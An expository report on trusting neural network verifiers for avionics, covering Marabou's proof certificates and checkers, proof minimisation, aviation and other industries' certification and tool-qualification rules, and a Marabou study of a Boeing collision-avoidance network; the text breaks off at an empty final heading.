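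### Why "proved" is harder to check than "false"

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, three neurons and an output *y*. In the equations below, *b* is the total going into a neuron and *f* is the neuron's output:

*b*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *f*₁ = ReLU(*b*₁)
*b*₂ = −2*f*₁, *f*₂ = ReLU(*b*₂)
*b*₃ = *f*₁, *f*₃ = ReLU(*b*₃)
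*y* = *f*₂ + 2*f*₃

Both inputs lie between 1 and 2. Suppose a verifier reports that *y* can reach 2, and gives *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 as the counterexample. Anyone can check this by running the network once, which gives *f*₁ = 1, *f*₂ = 0, *f*₃ = 1 and *y* = 2.

If the verifier instead reports that *y* can never be −1 or less, no single input can confirm the claim. The claim is easy to see in this network because *y* is a sum of non-negative numbers. In larger networks, the number of cases a proof must cover can double with each undecided ReLU. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for simple networks, and complexity theorists widely expect that no proof format for such problems always allows a short proof that no counterexample exists.

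### How Marabou records a proof

Marabou has had a proof-producing version since 2022. It encodes the bad outcome as a set of constraints, called a query, and tries to show that no values satisfy them all.

Most of the constraints are linear. There is an equation for each neuron's total and for the output, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The others are the ReLU constraints, such as *f*₁ = ReLU(*b*₁). For each ReLU, Marabou also adds a variable *a* = *f* − *b*, which is never negative because a ReLU's output is at least as large as its input. The toy network has seven equations:

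1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *b*₁ = 0
2. 2*f*₁ + *b*₂ = 0
3. *f*₁ − *b*₃ = 0
4. *f*₂ + 2*f*₃ − *y* = 0
5. *f*₁ − *b*₁ − *a*₁ = 0
6. *f*₂ − *b*₂ − *a*₂ = 0
7. *f*₃ − *b*₃ − *a*₃ = 0

The bad outcome is the bound *y* ≤ −1.

Marabou first gives only the linear part of the query to a linear programming solver. If that part has no solution, neither does the query. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the query into two cases. In the active case, *b* ≥ 0 and *a* = 0, so the output equals the input. In the inactive case, *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0. Because of the extra variable *a*, a split changes only the bounds, so every case has the same equations.

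Repeated splitting produces a tree. The certificate is a copy of this tree, with a list of weights at each leaf called a Farkas vector. It contains one weight for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results, which gives a new equation of the form

*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … = 0

where the *v*'s are the variables. It then works out how large the left side could possibly be, using a variable's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if it is negative. If even this maximum is below 0, the left side can't equal 0 and the case is impossible. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the linear part has no solution. The solver can construct them as it works.

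### Checking leaves by hand

In the paper's example leaf, the neurons with outputs *f*₂ and *f*₃ are both inactive, so *b*₃ is at most 0. The Farkas vector gives equation 3 a weight of −1, equation 4 a weight of −2 and the others 0:

−(*f*₁ − *b*₃) − 2(*f*₂ + 2*f*₃ − *y*) = −*f*₁ + *b*₃ − 2*f*₂ − 4*f*₃ + 2*y* = 0

The outputs *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are never negative, so their terms contribute at most 0. The *b*₃ term also contributes at most 0. Since *y* is at most −1, the last term is at most −2. The left side is therefore at most −2, but it has to equal 0. This contradiction proves that the leaf is impossible, and checking it takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison.

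The toy query doesn't need a case split. Without the assumption that the neuron is inactive, *b*₃ can be as large as 1, which raises the maximum to −1, still below 0. An even simpler vector gives equation 4 a weight of −1 and the rest a weight of 0.

The small network from the discussion of bound propagation, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) with *x* between −1 and 1, does need a split. Suppose the bad outcome is *y* ≥ 0.6, and Marabou splits on the first ReLU:

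- **Inactive case:** *f*₁ is 0. The output equation is *f*₁ − *f*₂ − *y* = 0, but its left side is at most 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.
- **Active case:** *a*₁ is 0. Combining the equations to eliminate *x* gives 0.5 + *a*₁ − *a*₂ − *y* = 0, but its left side is at most 0.5 + 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Both cases are impossible, so *y* never reaches 0.6. Without the split, *a*₁ could be as large as 1. The left side of the second equation could then reach 0.9, so there would be no contradiction.

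### Rules for tightening bounds

Marabou searches for tighter bounds to avoid too many splits. In the toy network, *f*₁ is never negative, so equation 2 implies that *b*₂ is at most 0. The ReLU must then output 0, so *f*₂ is also at most 0. This last step follows from how a ReLU works and not from equation 6, which allows *b*₂ = 0 with *f*₂ and *a*₂ both equal to 1.

The certificate therefore records such a step as a lemma. The lemma contains a Farkas vector that proves the starting bound, *b*₂ ≤ 0, and a rule that derives the new bound, *f*₂ ≤ 0, from it. Such rules need the same scrutiny as the LFSC rules behind Kind 2's proofs.

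### The checkers

Marabou has a built-in checker written in C++. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) points out that users must then trust the checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic and has no proof of correctness. If a leaf's maximum is really slightly above 0, rounding could make it appear slightly below. In tests by Isac and colleagues, one query either produced a proof that failed its check or ran out of memory, and they suspect numerical instability.

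Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a new checker, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the code they proved correct is also the code they run. The checker calculates with exact numbers of any length, so it does no rounding.

They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints of the original query. For the leaves, they proved that a valid vector rules out any solution, which is the part of the Farkas lemma needed for soundness. For each split, they proved that every solution of the query being split falls into one of the two cases. The checker also confirms that each split uses a ReLU constraint from the query. Otherwise a faulty verifier could split on a ReLU that doesn't exist and discard real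 counterexamples.

They compared the two checkers on 456 proofs, each smaller than 5 MB, and both checkers accepted all of them. These are the average times in seconds:

| Network | Finding the proof | Marabou's checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction, 137 ReLUs | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The Imandra checker was about 8,000 times slower than Marabou's on the first network and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic and from lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. Even so, 25 seconds per proof would be no obstacle for an aircraft project.

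A bigger limitation is that they switched off Marabou's ReLU-based lemmas for these tests. They had written code to check the lemmas but hadn't yet proved it sound. The lemmas are essential for larger networks, so the proved part of the checker can't yet handle the proofs a team would most want it to check.

### Making the proofs smaller

Proofs with lemmas can be very large. Isac and colleagues tested 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. The proofs contained 302,021 Farkas vectors on average. Each vector has one weight per equation, about 600 in total, though many are 0. Of the 180 queries, 57 ran out of memory at 16 GB.

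Marabou saves every lemma as it finds it, but most turn out to be unnecessary. The new method works backwards from each leaf to find the bounds that the contradiction uses. It keeps the lemmas that established those bounds, then does the same for those lemmas' own proofs. In the toy example, the contradiction at the leaf doesn't use the upper bound on *f*₂, so the method can remove the lemma *f*₂ ≤ 0.

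The method can also drop a lemma that the contradiction uses but doesn't need. In the toy leaf, the maximum is −2 with the lemma *b*₃ ≤ 0 and −1 without it. Since −1 is still a contradiction, the method can drop that lemma.

The table gives averages before and after minimisation, for queries that every version of the method solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Checking time (s) | Change in verification time |
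|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | +20.2% |
| Cora (handwritten digits) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +7.3% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +8.1% |

Minimisation shrank proofs by 37 to 82% and cut checking time by about 30 to 88%. It made verification 7 to 20% slower on five benchmarks and slightly faster on MaxLeaky. On Cora, checking a proof took longer than finding it before minimisation, but less time afterwards.

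Less minimisation sometimes worked better. A simpler version, which removes only lemmas that no contradiction uses, proved 107 of the ACAS Xu queries and never ran out of memory. The version in the table proved 96, and the original Marabou proved 82.

A team doesn't have to trust the minimiser, because the checker can examine the shortened proof. For example, the algorithm as printed in the paper removes a lemma even if doing so raises a leaf's maximum to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. A correct checker would reject that leaf, so the team would lose a proof but wouldn't accept a false one.

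These benchmarks include every one from the annual competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well. The largest network, from Cora, has 1,750 ReLUs. Marabou's proofs also cover only piecewise-linear activation functions, not curved ones such as tanh.

### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to simplify the network first. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate with two parts. The first proves the property for a smaller network, and the second proves that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce, so the property also holds for the original.

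The smaller network comes from CORA, a verification toolbox that merges neurons with similar bounds. Suppose two neurons each output values between 0.9 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5 to that neuron's total. CORA can remove both neurons and add the interval [4.5, 5] to the total instead. To check this step, a program only has to recompute the ranges and confirm that the new interval covers everything the removed neurons could contribute.

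The procedure writes proofs only after ordinary verification has succeeded on the smaller network. If the smaller network allows a bad output that the original can't produce, the procedure restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't yet measured how much it saves. Without the proof that the smaller network covers the original, a bug in the merging step could lead to a valid proof about an irrelevant network.

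### Certificates for bound propagation

Tools such as α,β-CROWN rely mainly on bound propagation, so Marabou's certificates don't help with them. Such a tool could instead record the range of each ReLU's input and the straight lines it used as bounds. For an input between −1 and 1, the upper line might be (*x* + 1)/2. A checker can confirm this line by checking only the two ends of the range, because between any two points on its graph, a ReLU never rises above the straight line joining them. At −1 both the line and the ReLU give 0, and at 1 both give 1. The checker would then confirm that the tool had combined the lines correctly.

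*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers by the kind of evidence they construct. Some find a solution to a related optimisation problem, which gives a guaranteed bound. Others divide the input set into pieces and bound the output on each piece, or calculate a set that contains every reachable output. A fourth group, which includes Marabou, shows that no combination of active and inactive ReLUs is consistent with a violation of the property being checked. A verifier can construct this evidence without saving it in a form that another program can check.

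Two papers from December 2025 describe what such a form might look like. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), each propagation step has its own certificate, written in exact fractions. The paper also proves that when linear constraints on *d* variables contradict each other, at most *d* + 1 of them are needed to show it, which limits the size of each leaf's proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. Checking each leaf is therefore fast, though there may be a huge number of leaves. The paper supports its claims with a worked example and makes no claims about performance.

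*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a programming language and theorem prover with a small core that checks proofs. It can calculate interval and CROWN-style bounds itself, or check certificates from outside verifiers. When it checks certificates, the team does not have to trust the outside verifiers, but must still trust Lean and TorchLean's description of each network operation.

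### Proving the bounding rules sound automatically

A certificate covers one result, but a single proof can show that a tool's bounding rules are sound for any network. Researchers usually write such proofs by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure called ProveSound that automates them.

A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. For example, the verifier DeepPoly has a rule for a ReLU whose input *x* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. The lower bound on the output is 0, and the upper bound is the line

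*u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

For a range from −1 to 1, this is again the line (*x* + 1)/2. ProveSound has to show that if the bounds going into a rule are correct, the bounds coming out are also correct.

The rule is hard to check because it must work in every network, and a DeepPoly bound for one neuron can refer to neurons anywhere else. ProveSound uses a symbolic network, a fragment with unknown values that stands for any place where the rule could apply. An SMT solver then searches for values that break the rule. If the developer had forgotten to subtract *l* and written *ux*/(*u* − *l*), the solver could find the mistake at *l* = −1, *u* = 1 and *x* = 1, where the line gives 0.5 but the ReLU gives 1.

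Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound can verify rules for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of learned parameters. The team no longer has to trust a long handwritten proof, but it must still trust ProveSound and its SMT solver. In DO-333's terms, ProveSound helps justify the method.

ProveSound checks a verifier's rules but not the code that applies them. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and complicated to verify directly. ProveSound would probably have missed auto_LiRPA's average-pooling bug, because the rule for taking an average was correct but the code applied it to the wrong blocks of values.

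### Certifiers that are themselves proved correct

If a tool is simple enough, its code can also be proved correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes such a tool, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification.

The specification defines an output as robust if every input within a distance *e* of the original input gets the same top-scoring answer. For each pair of possible answers, the program calculates a limit on how quickly the gap between their scores can change. Suppose the top answer scores 8 and the next scores 5, and the gap can shrink by at most 10 for each unit of distance. The second answer can't overtake the first until the input has moved by at least 0.3, so the program can certify the result for any smaller distance. It may answer "Certified" only if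 robustness holds for every input that could have produced those scores.

This approach needs no certificate for each result, and a bug in the program's logic can't lead to a false answer unless Dafny has missed it. The team still has to trust Dafny and the compiler. The program also proves only robustness, so it can't show, for example, that a collision avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. Its proof assumes real-number arithmetic, the same assumption that let rounding produce false certificates in Murray's tests of a verified certifier.

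### Matching the proof to the deployed network

All these approaches start from a formal description of the network or of the rules for analysing it. The Imandra theorem starts from Marabou's list of constraints, so if Marabou copies a weight incorrectly when it builds that list, the Imandra checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof back to the specification an engineer writes.

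The usual file formats make that harder. Cordeiro and colleagues note that neither ONNX nor VNN-LIB, the usual language for stating the property, has a formally defined meaning. ONNX's documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence that doesn't give the formula. For other operations it refers readers to separate libraries. In VNN-LIB, an engineer can only ask whether a bad outcome is possible, so an engineer who wants to prove that a property always holds has to negate it by hand.

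The input range can also be wrong. Many networks expect inputs scaled to a small range, such as −1 to 1. If an engineer specifies a distance range in feet instead, the certificate may cover only inputs that the network never receives. A team could catch this by checking that a few recorded flight inputs fall inside the specified range.

George and colleagues list other ordinary mistakes, such as using a different convention for padding the edges of an image. They write that a robustness certificate for the wrong convention "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". TorchLean reduces this risk by using one description of the network for both running and verifying it. It can interpret that description in exact arithmetic or in 32-bit floating point. However, its fast GPU routines run outside Lean and remain unverified, and an airborne program written in C would also be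 outside Lean.

Rounding on the aircraft's computer also needs separate evidence because the query describes an ideal network, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge. A team can combine a certificate with a rounding margin. In the two-neuron example, suppose rounding can change *y* by at most 0.01. The team would ask Marabou to rule out *y* ≥ 0.59 instead of *y* ≥ 0.6. In the active case the maximum becomes 0.5 − 0.59 = −0.09, which is still a contradiction, so the deployed output stays below 0.6. The checker confirms the arithmetic in this argument, but the team has to prove the 0.01 limit separately, for the number format and operations the computer uses.

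## What regulators and standards accept as evidence for neural networks

A proof about a neural network helps an applicant only if an authority will accept it. As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has guidance for airborne neural networks with the standing that DO-178C has for ordinary software. EASA has published concept papers and proposed new specifications, SAE International and EUROCAE are finishing a joint standard, and the FAA has a roadmap.

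| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published, but not definitive guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft; comments were due by 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
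| FAA roadmap (2024) | Statement of principles |

The existing rules fit neural networks badly because they rely on tracing code to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, explains that people design ordinary software to be readable and can trace its source code to functional requirements. Training produces a network's low-level design, so nobody can directly trace that design to what the aircraft needs. A network with 100,000 weights might need only a few dozen lines of code, which would be the same even if every weight were wrong.

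### EASA's concept papers and proposed specifications

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets objectives for systems that use machine learning. EASA calls the objectives usable but says the paper isn't "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still apply them to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, a document that records how a project will handle a specific certification question.

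The paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how people and machines share the work and are unrelated to software levels A to E. EASA (2026) said when it released Proposed Issue 03 that the draft adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

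In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says an applicant must show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The evidence EASA expects includes robustness testing and controls on training data quality. It suggests that authorities ask how the applicant verified the model's generalisation (its performance on data it wasn't trained on) and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases.

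Tests alone can't fully answer that last question, because no finite test set covers every input, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out.

The proposed specifications are a step towards binding rules. EASA drafted them in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. The terms of reference also list certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance among the documents EASA intends to amend, so the changes could eventually affect the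 guidance that applicants use for airborne software.

### Tools for training and verification

EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities states that a tool containing AI may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C has a very similar rule for ordinary tools, so an applicant has little reason to expect easier treatment for a neural network verifier.

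The same reasoning suggests that a team could test the trained network instead of qualifying the training software, because the weights become part of the airborne software, as a compiler's output does. But if the team cuts back on those tests because a verifier returned "proved", it relies more heavily on the verifier.

EASA hasn't yet told applicants which tools to use. It expected to develop its means of compliance using research, certification projects and industry standards. The research included the MLEAP project, which EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says aimed to recommend methods and tools for meeting the requirements on machine learning components. In 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* still found no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for several of EASA's central concepts.

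### Verifying the network twice

EASA's approach to machine learning draws on a development process it worked out with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process with a W-shaped diagram. The team first prepares the data, trains the network and evaluates it on test data. It then implements the network on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

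Cima and colleagues describe as fundamental the requirement that a neural network's performance guarantees still hold after it moves to the operational environment. This is the neural network version of property preservation. A verifier that is sound only for exact arithmetic can support verification before the move, but the team needs further evidence, such as a rounding margin, for verification after it.

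The report carries a disclaimer that it isn't binding advice and creates no expectations about future certification.

### ForMuLA and the case for formal methods

EASA studied formal verification of neural networks in a joint project with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. Their April 2023 report is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, which are all relevant to key objectives in the concept paper.

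Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. For a network *f*, a team might choose limits δ and ε and try to prove that

if |*x* − *x*′| ≤ δ, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for all inputs *x* and *x*′ in the operational domain. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. A stability property for such a network might be that changing a vibration reading by 1% never changes the estimate by more than ten hours.

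Proving this near one recorded input is much easier than proving it for the whole domain, because *x* is fixed and the verifier only has to bound *f*(*x*′). For the whole domain, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, one for *x* and one for *x*′. If each copy has *n* undecided ReLUs, the number of possible cases rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. EASA lists tool scalability among the problems that need more work.

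ForMuLA argues for formal methods but doesn't recommend a particular method or tool. The bearing estimates were for maintenance on the ground, so the project doesn't show that EASA would accept a proof as evidence for a network that helps control an aircraft.

### Which inputs a proof should cover

A team also has to describe the operational domain in a form a verifier can use. Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace points out that a counterexample outside the domain is irrelevant to certification. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* says that teams commonly take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. This assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often false for sensor readings.

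Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, and never differ by more than 5 degrees. If the verifier allows every combination of readings, the domain is a square with an area of 100 × 100 = 10,000. The combinations that can occur form a diagonal band with an area of 10,000 − 95² = 975. More than 90% of the square consists of combinations that never occur, and a counterexample there could prevent a proof even if the network is correct on every combination that can occur.

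Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the recorded points. In this example, the hull would lie within the band. Leading verifiers can handle it directly, and Liu reports that the approach worked on industrial-size aerospace networks.

The proof over the smaller domain doesn't cover some sensor failures. If one sensor fails and reads 0 while the other reads 80, for example, the pair lies outside the hull. A team could add code that rejects readings more than 5 degrees apart and show that this code always runs before the network. The hull may also leave out legitimate conditions that nobody recorded, so the team would need a similar check at the hull's other edges.

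### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, is the closest thing to a machine learning counterpart of DO-178C. A joint committee has been working on it since 2019. In August 2025 the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the same target in October. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027. The published standard won't be law, and an authority will have to recognise it before applicants can use it as they use DO-178C.

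The committee's 2025 presentation describes draft 7, so details may have changed. The first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also covers software only up to Level C, which excludes networks whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

That limit would also affect tool qualification. If authorities apply DO-330 to neural network verifiers unchanged, a verifier for Level C software needs only TQL-5, even if the team uses its results to drop other checks. The text of the committee's slides doesn't mention formal methods or tool qualification, though the standard itself may cover both.

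The slides describe a performance-based approach, in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For example, a network might be required to identify 99% of the signs it sees. No verifier can prove that from the network alone, because the percentage depends on how often each kind of image occurs in service. A verifier can only rule out particular bad outputs. Because a network could produce such an output and still meet the threshold, a standard based on thresholds may give applicants less reason to use a verifier.

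### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Its principles include working within existing aviation safety requirements and treating AI as a tool, not a person. The FAA also wants different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. A proof about one set of weights suits learned AI, but it no longer applies if the weights change in service.

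These principles aren't objectives that an applicant can meet one by one, and they don't specify what evidence a trained network needs or how to qualify a verifier. The FAA has continued to work with industry and hosted the August 2025 meeting where the committee presented its draft standard.

### A runway-sign detector at Level D

Without new rules, an applicant can try to certify a neural network under the existing ones. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel did this as an exercise for three uses of a network that finds runway signs in camera images. If the network only helps to read signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them, a failure is minor and Level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it needs Level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it needs Level B or A.

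The team worked through the Level D version. They generated about 1,000 images of signs at four airports with a flight simulator, selected 500, and kept 30% of these for testing. They added about 50 real images, mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network needed a precision above 95%, and it averaged more than 99% on the combined test images.

Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements. A written requirement specifies that the network must detect certain signs, and the labelled images show what that means. Reviewers checked the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would check written requirements, and traced each group of test images to a requirement. Level D doesn't require low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the team didn't have to meet the objectives that suit neural networks least. They concluded that a project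 could meet all the Level D objectives this way.

The conclusion is plausible for the process, but the test results are weaker evidence than the 99% figure suggests. A network that succeeded on only 95% of real images would still get 50 out of 50 right about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The team also retrained the network several times after studying its failures on the test images. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of test data can invalidate guarantees about new data, so developers must carefully control it.

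The team calculated precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, so a false detection in an ordinary image didn't lower the score. In poor light or visibility, the network passed if it identified a sign correctly or reported nothing. The second criterion may be reasonable for a convenience feature, but a system that brakes the aircraft couldn't safely miss every sign in fog.

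Dmitriev and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration of the process, and no authority assessed it. They ran the tests on a PC and left out integration with the aircraft's hardware.

Structural coverage becomes a problem at Level C and above, because a few images may be enough to execute every line of a network's code, and this provides very little evidence that the weights are right. The researchers were considering other measures, such as recording which neurons the tests activate, or monitoring the network in flight for activations outside the range seen in normal tests. They were also considering a second, dissimilar system that would allow the network to stay at Level D.

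Formal verification wasn't on their list. A verifier could show that small changes to a particular image don't stop the network from detecting the sign in it, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that contains a runway sign. DO-333 lets proofs replace structural coverage only if the requirements are complete, and a few robustness properties would be far from complete.

### How other industries decide how far to trust a tool

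Other industries face the same question about verification tools, but group the tools differently.

| Standard | Classes | What determines the class |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | TCL1 to TCL3 | Whether a tool error could affect safety, and how likely the project is to prevent or detect it |
| IEC 61508 (general functional safety) | T1 to T3 | Whether the tool can put an error into the program, fail to reveal one, or do neither |
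| EN 50716 (rail software) | T1 to T3 | Same as IEC 61508 |
| IEC 60880 (the most critical nuclear software) | No comparable numbered classes | The consequences of a tool fault, and whether other steps would catch it |

Under IEC 61508, a text editor might be a class T1 tool, a test tool T2 and a compiler T3. A neural network verifier would be T2 because it can miss a fault but can't introduce one. It stays T2 even if the team drops its tests after a "proved" result. The team must separately assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. EN 50716, which replaced the rail standard EN 50128 in 2023, uses the same classes.

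ISO 26262 takes more account of the other checks on a project. A verifier is TCL1, and needs no qualification, if the developer has high confidence that those checks would catch a false "proved" result, and TCL3 if they are unlikely to catch one. Ordinary tests are a poor basis for high confidence because they may miss the same inputs as a faulty verifier. A proof checker is a better basis, but the developer then has to classify the checker too.

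For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, ISO 26262 accepts evidence including experience with the tool, an assessment of its development process, and validation tests. It puts more weight on validation for the most safety-critical functions. Experience would be weak evidence for a neural network verifier because users often can't tell when the verifier is wrong, as with Marabou's false proofs in 2023.

None of these classes depends on soundness. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, and a verifier with a soundness theorem would both be T2 under IEC 61508. A developer could use the theorem to argue that the second tool is more trustworthy, but the classification doesn't require a theorem. DO-333, by contrast, requires applicants to justify the soundness of a formal method whatever the tool's qualification level.

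The draft of ISO 22440, a standard on functional safety and AI, includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI* (2026). The UK nuclear regulator hosts *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultant Adelard, on its website.

### Standards for assessing robustness

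The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, sensitivity (how much the output varies as the inputs change) and reachability (whether a system controlled by the network can enter a given state).

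Part 2 could help a team state a property and choose the inputs over which to prove it. It isn't a tool qualification standard and has no equivalent of TQL or TCL classes, so the team would still need another basis for trusting its verifier.

A draft technical specification, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, covers the verification and validation of AI systems, including with formal methods. According to a summary of the draft, formal methods complement testing but don't replace it. A team could cite the specification to support adding proofs to its tests, but would need something like DO-333 to justify dropping any tests.

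## Judging a neural network verifier's result by the avionics rules

In 2023 Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic. Engineers had already flown the network in a controlled experiment with two small aeroplanes. The study suits a trial review because the network is small, its inputs are ordinary measurements and the verdicts are mixed, although the researchers weren't asking for certification credit. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises the main results.

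### What Marabou proved and what it refuted

The network receives eight numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft, the relative speed and several angles. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, and its output sets a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route.

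To prove that the aircraft always keeps its distance, the researchers would have had to follow every encounter through time, and no algorithm can settle that question for all systems of this kind. They looked instead at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, and asked whether the network would choose a turn that brings them closer. Let β be the other aircraft's bearing from the nose of the controlled aircraft, ψ the difference between their headings, and ω the controlled aircraft's turn over the next second, all positive to the right. The distance then changes at a rate of

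*v*₂ cos(β − ψ) − *v*₁ cos(β − ω)

where *v*₁ is the speed of the controlled aircraft and *v*₂ that of the other. If the speeds are equal and the other aircraft is somewhere to the right, the distance shrinks whenever ω is greater than ψ. For example, if the other aircraft is heading 2 degrees further left, the controlled aircraft must turn left by at least 2 degrees.

The network can't turn the aircraft more than 3 degrees in a second, so the researchers considered only heading differences between −3 and 3 degrees, where a suitable turn would have prevented the violation. Marabou found violations at every bearing they sampled from 0 to 180 degrees. The researchers suspect that the simulator rarely produced these situations, so the network had little training on them.

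They also checked six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach and an aircraft so far away that no strong turn is needed. In five of the six, the network did not behave as they expected. Cofer describes the one success, in which the controlled aircraft always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart.

Finally, they tested local robustness at five points by asking whether small input changes could reverse the direction of the turn. At one of them, changes of up to 0.02 on the network's input scale switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. For the angles, which the network scales to between −1 and 1, 0.02 is 3.6 degrees.

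These checks cover very little of the input space. Heading differences from −3 to 3 degrees make up less than 2% of the circle. A robustness check at 0.02 covers a box 0.04 wide in each of eight dimensions, while the full ranges are between 0.7 and 2 wide. Five such boxes would fill about three trillionths of the space. Many of the remaining combinations can't occur, because some inputs depend on others, but the unchecked part is still very large. Cofer lists coverage of the input space as an open question.

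### Reviewing the proof step by step

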